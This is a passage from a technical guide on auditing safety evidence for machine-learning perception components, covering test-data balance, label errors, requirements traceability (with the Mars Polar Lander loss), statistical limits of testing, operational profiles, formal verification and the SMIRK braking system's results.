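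DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign because the rare signs are often the important ones. If one frame in 1,000 on real roads shows a stop sign, a model trained on those frames could be right 99.9% of the time by never reporting one. Training it on more pictures of stop signs gives it more chance to learn to recognize them.

Test data is instead used to estimate how the detector will perform in service. Hawkins notes that developers should not balance verification data in the same way. A calculation shows why, starting with a detector that finds 95% of stop signs and makes a false report in 1% of frames without one.

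| Test set of 100,000 frames | Frames with a stop sign | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of 43 signs, one in each frame | 2,326 | 2,209 | 977 | 69% |
| Frames as they occur on the road | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in both rows. The score in MLR1 includes precision, so developers could move that score towards or away from 0.90 by changing the mix of frames in the test set.

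Hawkins and colleagues point out that a dataset with equal numbers in each class can still be biased on other features, such as the weather or people's gender and race. For example, half the robot's pictures might contain pedestrians, but all of those pictures might have been taken in sunshine.

A test set that simply matches the conditions the system meets in operation contains few pictures of rare and dangerous conditions. In the stop-sign example, people outside the development team create the verification set and add extreme conditions, including combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

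Developers can use such pictures if they report the results for each condition separately. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians the robot meets appear in heavy rain, and the detector misses 10% of those and 0.1% of the others. It will miss about 0.3% of all pedestrians in service, but about 5% in a test set where half the pictures show heavy rain. The developers can recover the 0.3% by weighting the result for each condition by how often that condition occurs in service, if they have evidence for the 2%.

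They also have to match the test conditions to those in the requirement. Hawkins reports that the chosen stop-sign model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but MLR2 covers "high" fog. Until someone states which haze level counts as high, an auditor cannot tell whether the model passed.

### How far developers can trust the labels

Developers train and score models against labels, which are often inconsistent. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), an annotator outlined and named everything in 61 images twice, six months apart, and gave 82.4% of the pixels the same label both times. This is close to the 81% self-agreement found for web pages. In one image, the annotator labelled an area "snow" the first time and "ground" the second, and both could be right.

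Annotators tend to agree with their own earlier labels more than with other people's. For *ATLANTIS* (2021), a dataset of images of lakes, rivers and other water, three annotators relabelled 52 images that the researchers had chosen partly because they were difficult. They matched the approved labels on 90% to 95% of pixels in images that they had originally labelled themselves, and on 79% to 84% across all 52.

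A clear rule can remove some of the disagreement between labellers. If a detector has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, labellers need to know which part of the body to mark. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part closest to the roadway.

Annotators can agree on labels that are wrong or incomplete. In *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, individual annotators matched the group's consensus on about 87% of vehicle classes, but the consensus had a false-negative rate of 15.7% when compared with experts' labels. The agreement figure measures whether people give a vehicle the same name, so it does not account for vehicles that none of them marked.

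Missing labels are also the main problem in several widely used datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators search four of them again for unlabelled objects. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in the driving dataset KITTI and by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but by less than 10% in the other two. Part of the increase in KITTI comes from areas that its makers had marked as "don't care", and many of the added objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators had identified with high confidence, the missing boxes in KITTI fell from 57% to 2.4% of the original number.

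Even a few missing labels can matter for a safety requirement. Suppose the robot's test pictures contain 1,000 visible pedestrians and the labellers missed 40, mostly people half hidden behind parked cars. One detector finds 950 of the 960 labelled people and none of the other 40. Its measured recall is 0.99, but its true recall is 0.95. A better detector finds the same 950 and the other 40 too. Its measured recall is also 0.99, but it looks worse on the test because the 40 extra detections count as false alarms.

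Penquitt and colleagues find that better labels change the scores but largely preserve the ranking of models. Developers can therefore trust an imperfect test set more when choosing between models than when claiming that a model has reached a score of 0.90.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) turns the concern about labels into requirements that an auditor can check. The evidence includes proof that the annotators are competent, a report that someone has reviewed a stated percentage of the data, and an automatic score for each image. Developers must either exclude each image that scores below a threshold or have a person correct it.

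This last requirement covers only the errors that the software flags. Penquitt and colleagues tested current methods for finding label errors and found that they perform poorly on real mistakes, although earlier studies had shown good results on artificial ones. Excluding flagged images can also make the test set easier than real street scenes, because the software may flag an image for being hard to interpret, so correcting the label is safer than deleting the image.

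### How practitioners specify data

Industry interviews suggest that many projects lack clear data requirements to audit. Heyn and colleagues spoke to 19 people from five companies, including three car makers, and found no common approach to specifying data or labels. One engineer described customers who ask him to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which he has to break down into feasible requirements for each component.

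The participants valued variety in the data but had no agreed way to measure it. One asked how to tell whether a dataset includes enough children and enough variety among them. Participants also said that teams often discover the true operational design domain during development. Data requirements written at the start may therefore describe different conditions from those the vehicle will drive in.

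At a later workshop, participants voted inconsistent labelling the most pressing annotation problem. It received 16% of 31 votes, about one vote more than the next problems on the list, so the ranking is weak evidence. One interviewee's account is more informative. They said that hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently and given the same type of object different classes in different images. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) draws on the same interviews, so it is not independent support.

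*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. Some described traceable, version-controlled labelling guidelines, while others described rules that teams made up as they collected the data and changed halfway through a project, sometimes without updating the documents. Participants also mentioned uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If a team settles that question after labelling half its pictures, the dataset contains two definitions of "pedestrian". An auditor can separate them only if each batch is marked with the version of the guidelines the labellers used.

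A companion study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), sorts annotation problems into 18 types of error. Practitioners compared the list to safety engineers' catalogues of failure modes. The list excludes any problem that interviewees mentioned three times or fewer, so it may omit rare errors that matter for safety.

One participant in the first of these studies said that annotators "sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things". Developers could address that by showing annotators the safety requirement behind each instruction. For example, an annotator who knows that the car will judge distance from the edges of a box has a reason to draw the box tightly.

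## What a trace link asserts, and how reliable recorded links are

A team can show annotators the safety requirement behind a labelling instruction only if someone has recorded which requirement the instruction came from. Gotel and Finkelstein, in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), define requirements traceability as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement, forwards and backwards. They spent a year asking more than 100 practitioners what goes wrong with it. They held focus groups with 37 people at five sites of one British company and sent a questionnaire to 80 people, of whom 69% replied.

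"An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem" (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) divides a requirement's life into the periods before and after it enters the written specification. Tools of the time mostly helped engineers follow a requirement after that point, into the design and the code. But most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability arose earlier, when people were still working out what to require. The most common complaint was that engineers could not find or reach the people a requirement had come from.

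The delivery robot's argument assumes that pedestrians walk at 1.5 m/s or less. An engineer who wonders whether that covers running children needs to know if the figure came from a street survey, a textbook or a guess in a meeting. A list of contributors at the top of the document may not help. The practitioners Gotel and Finkelstein studied found such lists insufficient because responsibilities shift and people leave. The problem was worst in projects divided among several teams, and milder in small projects where a few people stayed involved throughout.

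People who record where requirements come from also do work that mainly benefits someone else. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles from 1992 to 2022 and found far less research on tracing requirements to their origins than on tracing them to code. Teams often think tracing takes too much effort, and commonly do it only to satisfy regulators of safety-critical systems. An auditor should be wary of links made for that reason alone, because mistakes may have gone unnoticed if nobody else used them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a related hazard in organisations that do risk management as an end in itself.

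### Types of link and directions of tracing

A trace link is useful only if its type is clear, because each type makes a different assertion.

| Type | Example from the robot | What the link asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Refines | "Report pedestrians at 5 m" refines "strike nobody" | The lower requirement helps to satisfy the higher one |
| Allocated to | "Report pedestrians at 5 m" is allocated to the detector | This component must meet the requirement |
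| Implemented by | "Brake within 0.1 s of a report" is implemented by a function in the planner's code | This code carries out the requirement |
| Verified by | "Slow by 2 m/s every second" is verified by the report of 200 stops | This evidence bears on whether the brakes meet the requirement |
| Justified by | The 5 m figure is justified by the stopping calculation | This is the reason for the requirement |

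"Refines" here covers any lower-level requirement that engineers write to help satisfy a higher one, including by decomposition.

The "implemented by" link is much less precise for a learned component. An engineer can link the planner's braking requirement to a few lines of code, but can link "report pedestrians" only to the whole model and its training data.

Engineers trace downwards to find unmet requirements. They start from each requirement and look for a component, an implementation and a test. If they find no code for "keep braking until the wheels stop", the planner probably does not do it.

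Engineers trace upwards, from code to requirements, to find functions that nobody asked for. Suppose the robot's code contains a routine that switches off the laser scanner so that technicians can push the robot into a van. No requirement mentions the routine, so tracing downwards from the requirements would never reach it. An engineer who starts from the code will find that the routine has no requirement, and can then ask what happens if it runs on a pavement.

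### What DO-178C requires

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to keep links that work in both directions between:

- the system requirements allocated to software and the high-level software requirements
- the high-level requirements and the low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly
- the low-level requirements and the source code
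- the requirements and the test cases, the test cases and the test procedures, and the procedures and their results.

The demands depend on the Design Assurance Level. At Level D, developers do not have to trace low-level requirements or source code. At Level A, the highest, they must also examine any machine code the compiler adds that they cannot trace to the source code.

A derived requirement has no parent requirement to trace to, so developers have to record why it exists. The system's safety assessors need to see it because they have assessed only the hazards of the functions they knew about.

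The standard has a second way to find functions that nobody asked for. Developers run tests based on the requirements and measure which code they execute. If some code never runs, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. This works for the planner, where different situations trigger different branches, but it reveals little about the detector, because nearly all of the detector's code runs on every picture.

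### Existing, correct and sufficient links

When developers report that every requirement is traced, an auditor could take that to mean three things:

1. A link exists from each requirement.
2. Each link is correct, so it leads to an item that really concerns the requirement.
3. The linked items are sufficient to establish that the requirement is met.

Suppose the robot's brakes must slow it by 2 m/s every second on dry and wet paving, and the requirement has a link to a test report. Software can confirm that the link exists, but someone has to open the report to find out whether it covers these brakes or an earlier model. If it covers the right brakes but only on dry paving, the link is correct but the evidence is insufficient. The auditor has to compare the test conditions with the requirement to discover this.

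The same distinction applies to links between requirements. A "refines" link asserts that a lower requirement helps meet the higher one, but not that it and its siblings are enough to meet it. In a safety case, the reason they are enough belongs in a side claim, and a "justified by" link should point to that claim. A traceability tool that shows links for 100% of requirements has checked only the first of the three claims.

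### The sentence that Mars Polar Lander's software never received

The Mars Polar Lander's legs probably produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and its software probably shut down the engines in response. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the investigation report by the Special Review Board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), follows the relevant requirement from the system document to the software document.

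A magnetic sensor in each leg detected contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The engineers wrote three numbered system requirements for this, and the first three rows of the table all come from the first one.

| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
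| Start reading them before entry, to keep the load on the processor constant | Be able to check them whether or not touchdown detection is enabled |
| Do not use the readings until 12 m above the surface (later changed to 40 m) | None |
| Test each sensor before use, and ignore any that appears to have failed | On enabling detection, mark a sensor as bad if two readings in a row show touchdown |
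| Base the decision on two readings in a row from one sensor | Report a landing after two readings in a row from any good sensor |

An auditor who counted numbered requirements would have found a software requirement for all three. The link from the first was correct, since both ends concerned reading the sensors 100 times a second, but it was insufficient because one sentence of that first requirement had no counterpart in the software requirements. Tracing upwards would not have revealed the omission, because every software requirement had a legitimate parent.

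The software then worked as follows:

1. It began reading the sensors well before landing, as required.
2. At about 1,500 m the legs unfolded and shook the sensors. If two readings in a row showed touchdown, the software stored "touchdown" for that leg.
3. The shaking stopped and the readings returned to normal, but no line of code reset the stored value.
4. About a minute later, at 40 m, the software tested the sensors. Their current readings were normal, so it marked them as good.
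5. It now had a good sensor, a stored touchdown and permission to act, so it stopped the engines.

The lander would have been descending at 13 m/s at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s (50 miles per hour).

The false signal was not rare. The software took a reading every 10 milliseconds, so a signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always appear in two consecutive readings. When engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, the signals lasted between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds, and both times at least one was long enough to stop the engines.

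Nobody tested this requirement. Unit tests check the stated software requirements, and the sentence stating this one was missing. The requirement was also missing from the list for system testing. The board thought a test for it could have caught the fault.

That would have depended on how the testers understood the word "use". The software stored the false touchdown signal above 40 m but did not act on it until 40 m. A tester who took "use" to mean stopping the engines could have confirmed that they kept running above 40 m, and passed the faulty code. The sentence was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it did not mention either. With a "justified by" link to that reason, the tester would have known to send a brief signal above 40 m and see what happened afterwards.

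A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, and the software team reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. The board believed that this engineer would probably have known about the signal and could have told the programmers. The requirement's text was easy to find, but the person who understood the hardware was absent, which is the difficulty that Gotel and Finkelstein's practitioners described.

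In June 1998, the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. Technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so the software could not receive the signal. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but the team did not repeat the unfolding test. Anyone who followed a link to the June test would have found a trial of the right legs and software, and would have had to read about the wiring to learn that the test gave no evidence about this fault.

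According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found compelling evidence that early engine shutdown destroyed the lander, but it had no flight data to confirm this and could not rule out other causes. The software fault itself is not in doubt. An engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, and the engines later stopped unexpectedly. The engineers fixed the fault with one line of code that resets the stored value.

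The JPL Special Review Board also found a fault in the software that was meant to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived from Earth. After landing, the software first looked for a command received since touchdown and, if there was none, skipped the rest of the procedure. A receiver that had failed during the descent could never receive that command, so the procedure would never replace it. Several tests continued past the landing, but in each one the testers set up the failure by sending commands after touchdown, which gave the software the command it was looking for. A "verified by" link from the backup requirement to those tests would have been correct even though the tests were insufficient. A separate command sequence could have made the switch a few days later in some cases, so this fault alone would not necessarily have ended the mission.

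### Evidence on the value and quality of links

Good links help people change a system. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. Participants had links for only half of the tasks, and they sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

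That is a large effect, and an auditor similarly has to find the relevant parts of an unfamiliar system. But the experiment compared working with links to working without them, so it did not measure how far a wrong link misleads someone. The participants were also asked to change software, not to judge its safety.

Real projects often have incomplete links. In 2014, Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues checked the records of seven safety-critical projects for the links that each project's applicable guidelines prescribed. None of the projects fully conformed. Mäder, Jones and colleagues had earlier examined ten submissions from medical-device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration. They found nine widespread traceability problems, which made it harder for the regulator to evaluate the devices' safety promptly.

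Both samples are too small to give a failure rate for industry as a whole, but they suggest that an auditor should expect gaps even where a regulator demands links. Rempel and Mäder (2016), in *A quality model for the systematic assessment of requirements traceability*, attribute such gaps to the mistakes people make when they create and maintain links. Comparing recorded links with a guideline mainly reveals missing links. The Mars Polar Lander's first sensor requirement, for example, would have passed such a check because it had a link of the right type.

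### Recovering links automatically

Ruiz et al. (2023), in *Why don't we trace*, observe that researchers keep proposing intelligent ways to create and maintain links, while fewer studies examine how practitioners see traceability. In one common approach, software compares the wording of requirements and tests and proposes the most similar pairs. A language model can then judge whether each pair is a real link.

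Developers score these tools by precision, the share of proposed links that are real, and recall, the share of real links that the tool finds. Both scores depend on a reference list of real links, which people usually compile. Links missing from that list distort the scores, just as missing labels distort a detector's scores.

Suppose the robot project has 200 requirements, 500 tests and 600 real links between them. A tool with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 would propose 900 links, 540 real and 360 false, and miss the other 60 real links. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each proposal could check all 900 in 30 hours. At the same rate, finding the 60 missed links by reading the other 99,100 possible pairs would take more than 3,000 hours. People can discard false links more easily than they can find missing ones, which is a reason to favour recall.

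For an auditor, the more dangerous error depends on what the links are for.

| Purpose | A missed link | A false link |
|---|---|---|
| Finding requirements without tests | A tested requirement looks untested, so someone searches for the test or repeats it | An untested requirement looks tested, so nobody writes the test |
| Deciding what to recheck after a change | Nobody rechecks something that the change affected | Someone rechecks something unnecessarily |

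In the first row, a missed link mostly wastes time, but a false one can hide a hazard. Suppose 20 of the robot's 200 requirements have no test. If the 360 false links are spread evenly across the requirements, 36 will connect those 20 to irrelevant tests. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one false link in ten would accept three or four of these, and several untested requirements would appear to have evidence.

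In the second row, the danger is instead a missed link. If a supplier changes the brake pads and the tool has missed the link between the braking requirement and the stopping calculation, nobody may check whether 5 m is still far enough. A single pair of precision and recall figures therefore cannot show whether a tool is good enough. The auditor also has to know how the developers used the tool and which requirements its errors affected.

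Better link recovery might not have saved the Mars Polar Lander. A tool that matched the first system requirement to the software requirement about reading the sensors would have proposed a correct link, but the third sentence would still have been missing from the software requirements. A language model could instead list every obligation in a requirement and look for a counterpart to each at the level below. For the lander's first sensor requirement, it should list three obligations and find counterparts for only two. Developers could measure how well a model does this by deleting sentences from complete specifications and counting how many of the deletions it finds.

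## What tests can show about an allocated requirement

A "verified by" link connects a requirement to a test report. Even when the link is correct and the tests cover the right conditions, the results may be only weak evidence that the requirement is met. How strong the evidence is depends on how many tests the developers ran, whether the results are independent of one another, and how closely the test inputs resemble the inputs the system receives in use.

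### Passing many tests in a row

Suppose a component fails on each use with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier uses. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the failure probability is below p, developers choose n so that a component failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

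Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a component that breaks the limit would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The chance that a component that passed meets its requirement also depends on how good the component was likely to be before the test, so it need not be 95%.

The table applies the formula to the lane-centring car and the delivery robot.

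| Requirement | Failures allowed | Tests to pass without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The lane detector's recall is above 0.910 | 9 in 100 | 32 visible markings |
| The lane detector's precision is above 0.995 | 5 in 1,000 | 598 reported markings |
| The robot's detector stays within its risk budget | 5 in a million | About 600,000 pedestrians |
| The robot rarely strikes a pedestrian | 1 per million km | About 3 million km |
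| The car stays within the safe drivable area | 10⁻⁸ per hour | About 300 million hours |

One car would need 34,000 years to complete the last test, and 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years. The robot's safety case uses 20,000 labelled pictures as evidence for the detector. Even if the detector made no mistakes on them, that result would rule out only miss rates above 150 in a million, which is 30 times the budget.

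Developers can allow for some failures if they run more tests. To allow the robot's detector one miss, they would need to test it on about 950,000 pedestrians. Even a good component can fail the test that allows no misses. For example, a detector that misses people at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of finding all 600,000.

If the developers retrain the model after a failure, they have to start counting passes again, because the earlier ones came from a different model. An auditor should also ask how many attempts the developers made. A component exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any single attempt, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20.

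### The limits of testing for very rare failures

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same model of independent tests with a constant failure probability. Its example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

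Butler and Finelli then ask whether developers could save time with a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's reliability from the drop in its failure rate as developers fix bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of fixing. If that trend continued, developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

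Systems that rarely receive an input are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a car's camera, which delivers many frames a second.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

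### What decomposition does to the amount of testing

Decomposition seems to avoid the need for impractically long tests. Testing the lane-centring car requires 300 million hours of driving without a failure, but testing its detector requires only 32 markings for recall and 598 for precision, which a test team could finish in a morning.

The two tests can be small only because of the satisfaction argument. They support the car's requirement only if that argument is right about how long errors last from frame to frame, which neither test measures.

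The robot's laser scanner may miss at most one in 20 of the people that the detector misses. By the formula, the scanner has to find 59 of them without a miss. The detector misses only one person in 10,000, so the engineers would have to run it past about 590,000 pedestrians to collect 59 misses. The decomposition saves almost no testing, since testing the detector and scanner together against the original limit would take about 600,000 pedestrians.

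The engineers can save effort by staging the difficult cases, for example with volunteers in black coats at dusk, but they then have to argue that the staged cases resemble the ones the detector misses in service. Butler and Finelli raise the same difficulty for redundant software. When the required failure rates are this low, they argue, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

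### Why 20,000 frames are not 20,000 tests

The formula counts independent tests, but errors tend to persist across consecutive video frames.

Suppose the robot's 20,000 pictures come from 200 approaches to a pedestrian, with 100 frames in each. If all the frames of an approach succeed or fail together, the developers have 200 results, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 1.5%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate an effective sample size:

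effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames in each approach, and ρ is the correlation between errors within an approach. When ρ is 0.5, the 20,000 frames provide about as much information as 400 independent frames.

Published results from SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency braking system, show how strongly errors can cluster. In its final model test, SMIRK's detector missed the pedestrian in 210 of about 152,000 frames taken within 80 m. If those misses had fallen at random, about 3 of the five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports 201 such sequences.

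Similar frames can also end up in both the training and test data, and a model may then do well on a test frame because it trained on the one before it. When SMIRK's developers split their development data, they kept all frames from each video in the same subset.

### The mix of inputs

Independent tests still measure the failure rate only for the mix of inputs that the developers chose. An operational profile states how often each kind of input occurs in use, and it can differ between two places where the same robot works. If the detector misses 10 in a million people on foot and 1,000 in a million wheelchair users, it misses 10 in a million people on a street without wheelchair users, but about 60 in a million outside a hospital where one person in 20 uses a wheelchair.

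Dong and colleagues build the operational profile into their estimate of a model's reliability. They work in four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Use collected data to estimate the share of operational inputs that fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the model gets them wrong.
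4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use, and add the results.

In symbols, λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the share of use in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate there. Dong and colleagues also combine the cells' uncertainties into an upper confidence bound on λ.

The method has seven numbered assumptions, and its definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent. The table lists the main assumptions and ways each could fail for the robot.

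| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| All inputs in a small enough cell share one correct label | A distant child may differ from an empty pavement by only a few pixels |
| The data has the same mix as operation | The developers may have balanced the data for training |
| In every cell, the model does better than random guessing | The model may miss every wheelchair user seen from behind |
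| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Rain may change some pixels much more than others |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One labelling mistake may affect thousands of cells |

The third assumption matters most for safety because of how the method treats cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct label in these cells, so Dong and colleagues sample each cell and treat the model's most frequent answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method estimates its failure rate there as zero.

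In the paper's first worked example, a model classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across the cells is 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often it comes up in operation raises the rate to 0.49%, because both the errors and the operational data cluster near the middle of the square.

An auditor should question the confidence bound in this example. The published figures are a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. The formula gives this bound only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, as labelled, the bound should be about 0.009.

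Both figures are well below the model's 1.8% error on its test data. Dong and colleagues take the low average across the cells as a sign that the model is robust. The labelling of empty cells could also explain the low average.

Pictures have too many pixels to divide into cells in this way, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers and test a random sample of small regions around real pictures. The estimate then also depends on whether the compression keeps the details that matter for safety, such as a small child in the background.

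### Coverage of neural networks

Structural coverage, the share of the code that tests execute, can reveal forgotten cases in the planner but provides little information about the detector. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

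Researchers have tried to make the measure more demanding with neuron coverage, which counts a neuron only if some test pushes its output above a threshold. DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise neuron coverage and make similar driving models disagree. But a network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of neurons above and below the threshold, and full coverage requires only that each neuron exceed it once. A few pictures of joggers in sunshine might do that, so high neuron coverage would not show that the tests included a wheelchair.

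Tools like this can still find faults worth fixing. Dong and colleagues call this debug testing and distinguish it from assessment testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. If a tool searches for failures and finds 500, the developers learn where the model fails but not how often it will meet those inputs in use.

### What a formal proof adds

In formal verification, a solver tries to prove that a model gives the same answer for every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a set limit. No number of tests can establish this. A high-definition frame has six million values, and if each may rise or fall by one brightness level, the number of variants has nearly three million digits. A successful proof covers all of them, so the result needs no confidence level.

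The proof covers only versions of that picture in which no pixel changes by more than the limit. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by more than that, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also shows only that the model's answer stays the same, so if the model misses the person in the original picture, the proof may show that it misses them in every variant.

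Dong and colleagues add that solvers do not scale well to large models and inputs, and that when a proof fails, a yes-or-no answer does not show how common the failures are. They prefer to estimate what proportion of inputs in the region the model gets wrong.

They also suggest using proofs within their method, but note that a solver's proof usually covers only a region smaller than a cell. For images, even a slightly smaller region has only a tiny fraction of the cell's volume. A handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels. If a proof reaches 99% of the way to the edge of the cell in every pixel, it covers 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or less than 0.04%. If the engineers cautiously count the rest as failures, the proof contributes almost nothing to the reliability estimate.

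Making a model more robust can make it less accurate. Dong and colleagues trained a small ground vehicle's traffic-sign detector to resist images altered to mislead it. The detector's mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can harm overall reliability.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that formal methods for neural networks are among the techniques being explored for complying with European aviation rules. A proof would be most useful for inputs with few dimensions, such as a handful of sensor readings, because a solver can then cover a large part of the operating range.

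### SMIRK, from the braking requirement to the results

SMIRK's developers published the whole chain from the system requirement to the test results, so an auditor can follow it. The system runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian. Its safety requirement is to begin emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

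The developers divide this into two requirements for the learned component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, and it must reject objects that do not resemble its training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. A detector handles the first requirement. For the second, an outlier detector compresses the relevant part of the image, tries to reconstruct it, and rejects the object if the reconstruction is poor.

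Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 images. The images came from 1,888 simulated scenarios with three human figures and two basic shapes, none of which the developers had used in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
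| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version of SMIRK meets all its requirements as written, although *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the system does. The detector alone makes too many false detections. With the outlier detector added, too many sequences contain repeated misses, because the requirement is success in 99% of sequences and the test accepted 97%. The difference may be a drafting error, but an auditor would have to find out which figure the developers meant and why it is safe.

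The 93% figure also needs to be justified. The developers took it from an example in AMLAS and checked it through a feasibility analysis and system tests, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

The developers also report results for slices of the data, which reveal problems that the totals hide:

- **Partly visible pedestrians.** The detector missed 16% of pedestrians at the edge of the picture, and 22% with the outlier detector, against an overall limit of 7%. They make up only 0.5% of the images, so they barely affect the total. Some of them are people just entering the camera's view.
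- **Children.** Overall recall was 0.94, but most of the misses were more than 80 m away, beyond the range of the requirements. Within 80 m, the component found 99.4% of children.
- **The road worker.** The only man in the test set is a construction worker. Adding the outlier detector raised the number of misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for him.

The outlier detector is meant to prevent unnecessary braking, but it also added misses, and the worker, whose job puts him in the road, accounts for 92% of them. It probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar because the training figures wore casual or business clothes. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one mistake could prevent it from braking for him at all.

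The result for false detections is also limited, because the test set contained cubes and pyramids in otherwise empty countryside. The developers acknowledge that simulated data offers little variety in things that are not pedestrians. Some of the recorded false detections were in fact children with badly fitting bounding boxes, for whom braking would have been correct.

Finally, the developers tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25. Even if these had been a random sample, they would rule out only failure rates above 11%. The four scenarios with the road worker all ended without a collision. But if SMIRK failed to brake for him in 4% of approaches, it would still pass four tests in a row 85% of the time.

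In two of the 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian, but both tests count as passes because SMIRK's requirement is to begin braking, and it did. In the first, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, which had slowed to 3.1 m/s on impact. In the second, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which was still travelling at 15.99 m/s on impact. The second collision came about a second after the start, so an auditor should ask why full braking slowed the car so little in that time.

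## Component contracts, modular safety cases and model updates

SMIRK's developers built both the detector and the outlier detector, so they could test the two together. Many engineers instead buy a component, or replace one after the rest of the system has passed its tests, and have to work out which earlier evidence still applies. Contracts help with this by specifying what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

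### Combining and replacing components

The delivery robot's detector and planner might have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight, a usable picture every 0.1 s, and a speed of at most 2.2 m/s so that pictures do not blur | It reports any pedestrian within 5 m, within 0.2 s |
| Planner | The detector reports any pedestrian within 5 m, within 0.2 s | It orders full braking within 0.1 s of a report and keeps the speed to 2.2 m/s or less |

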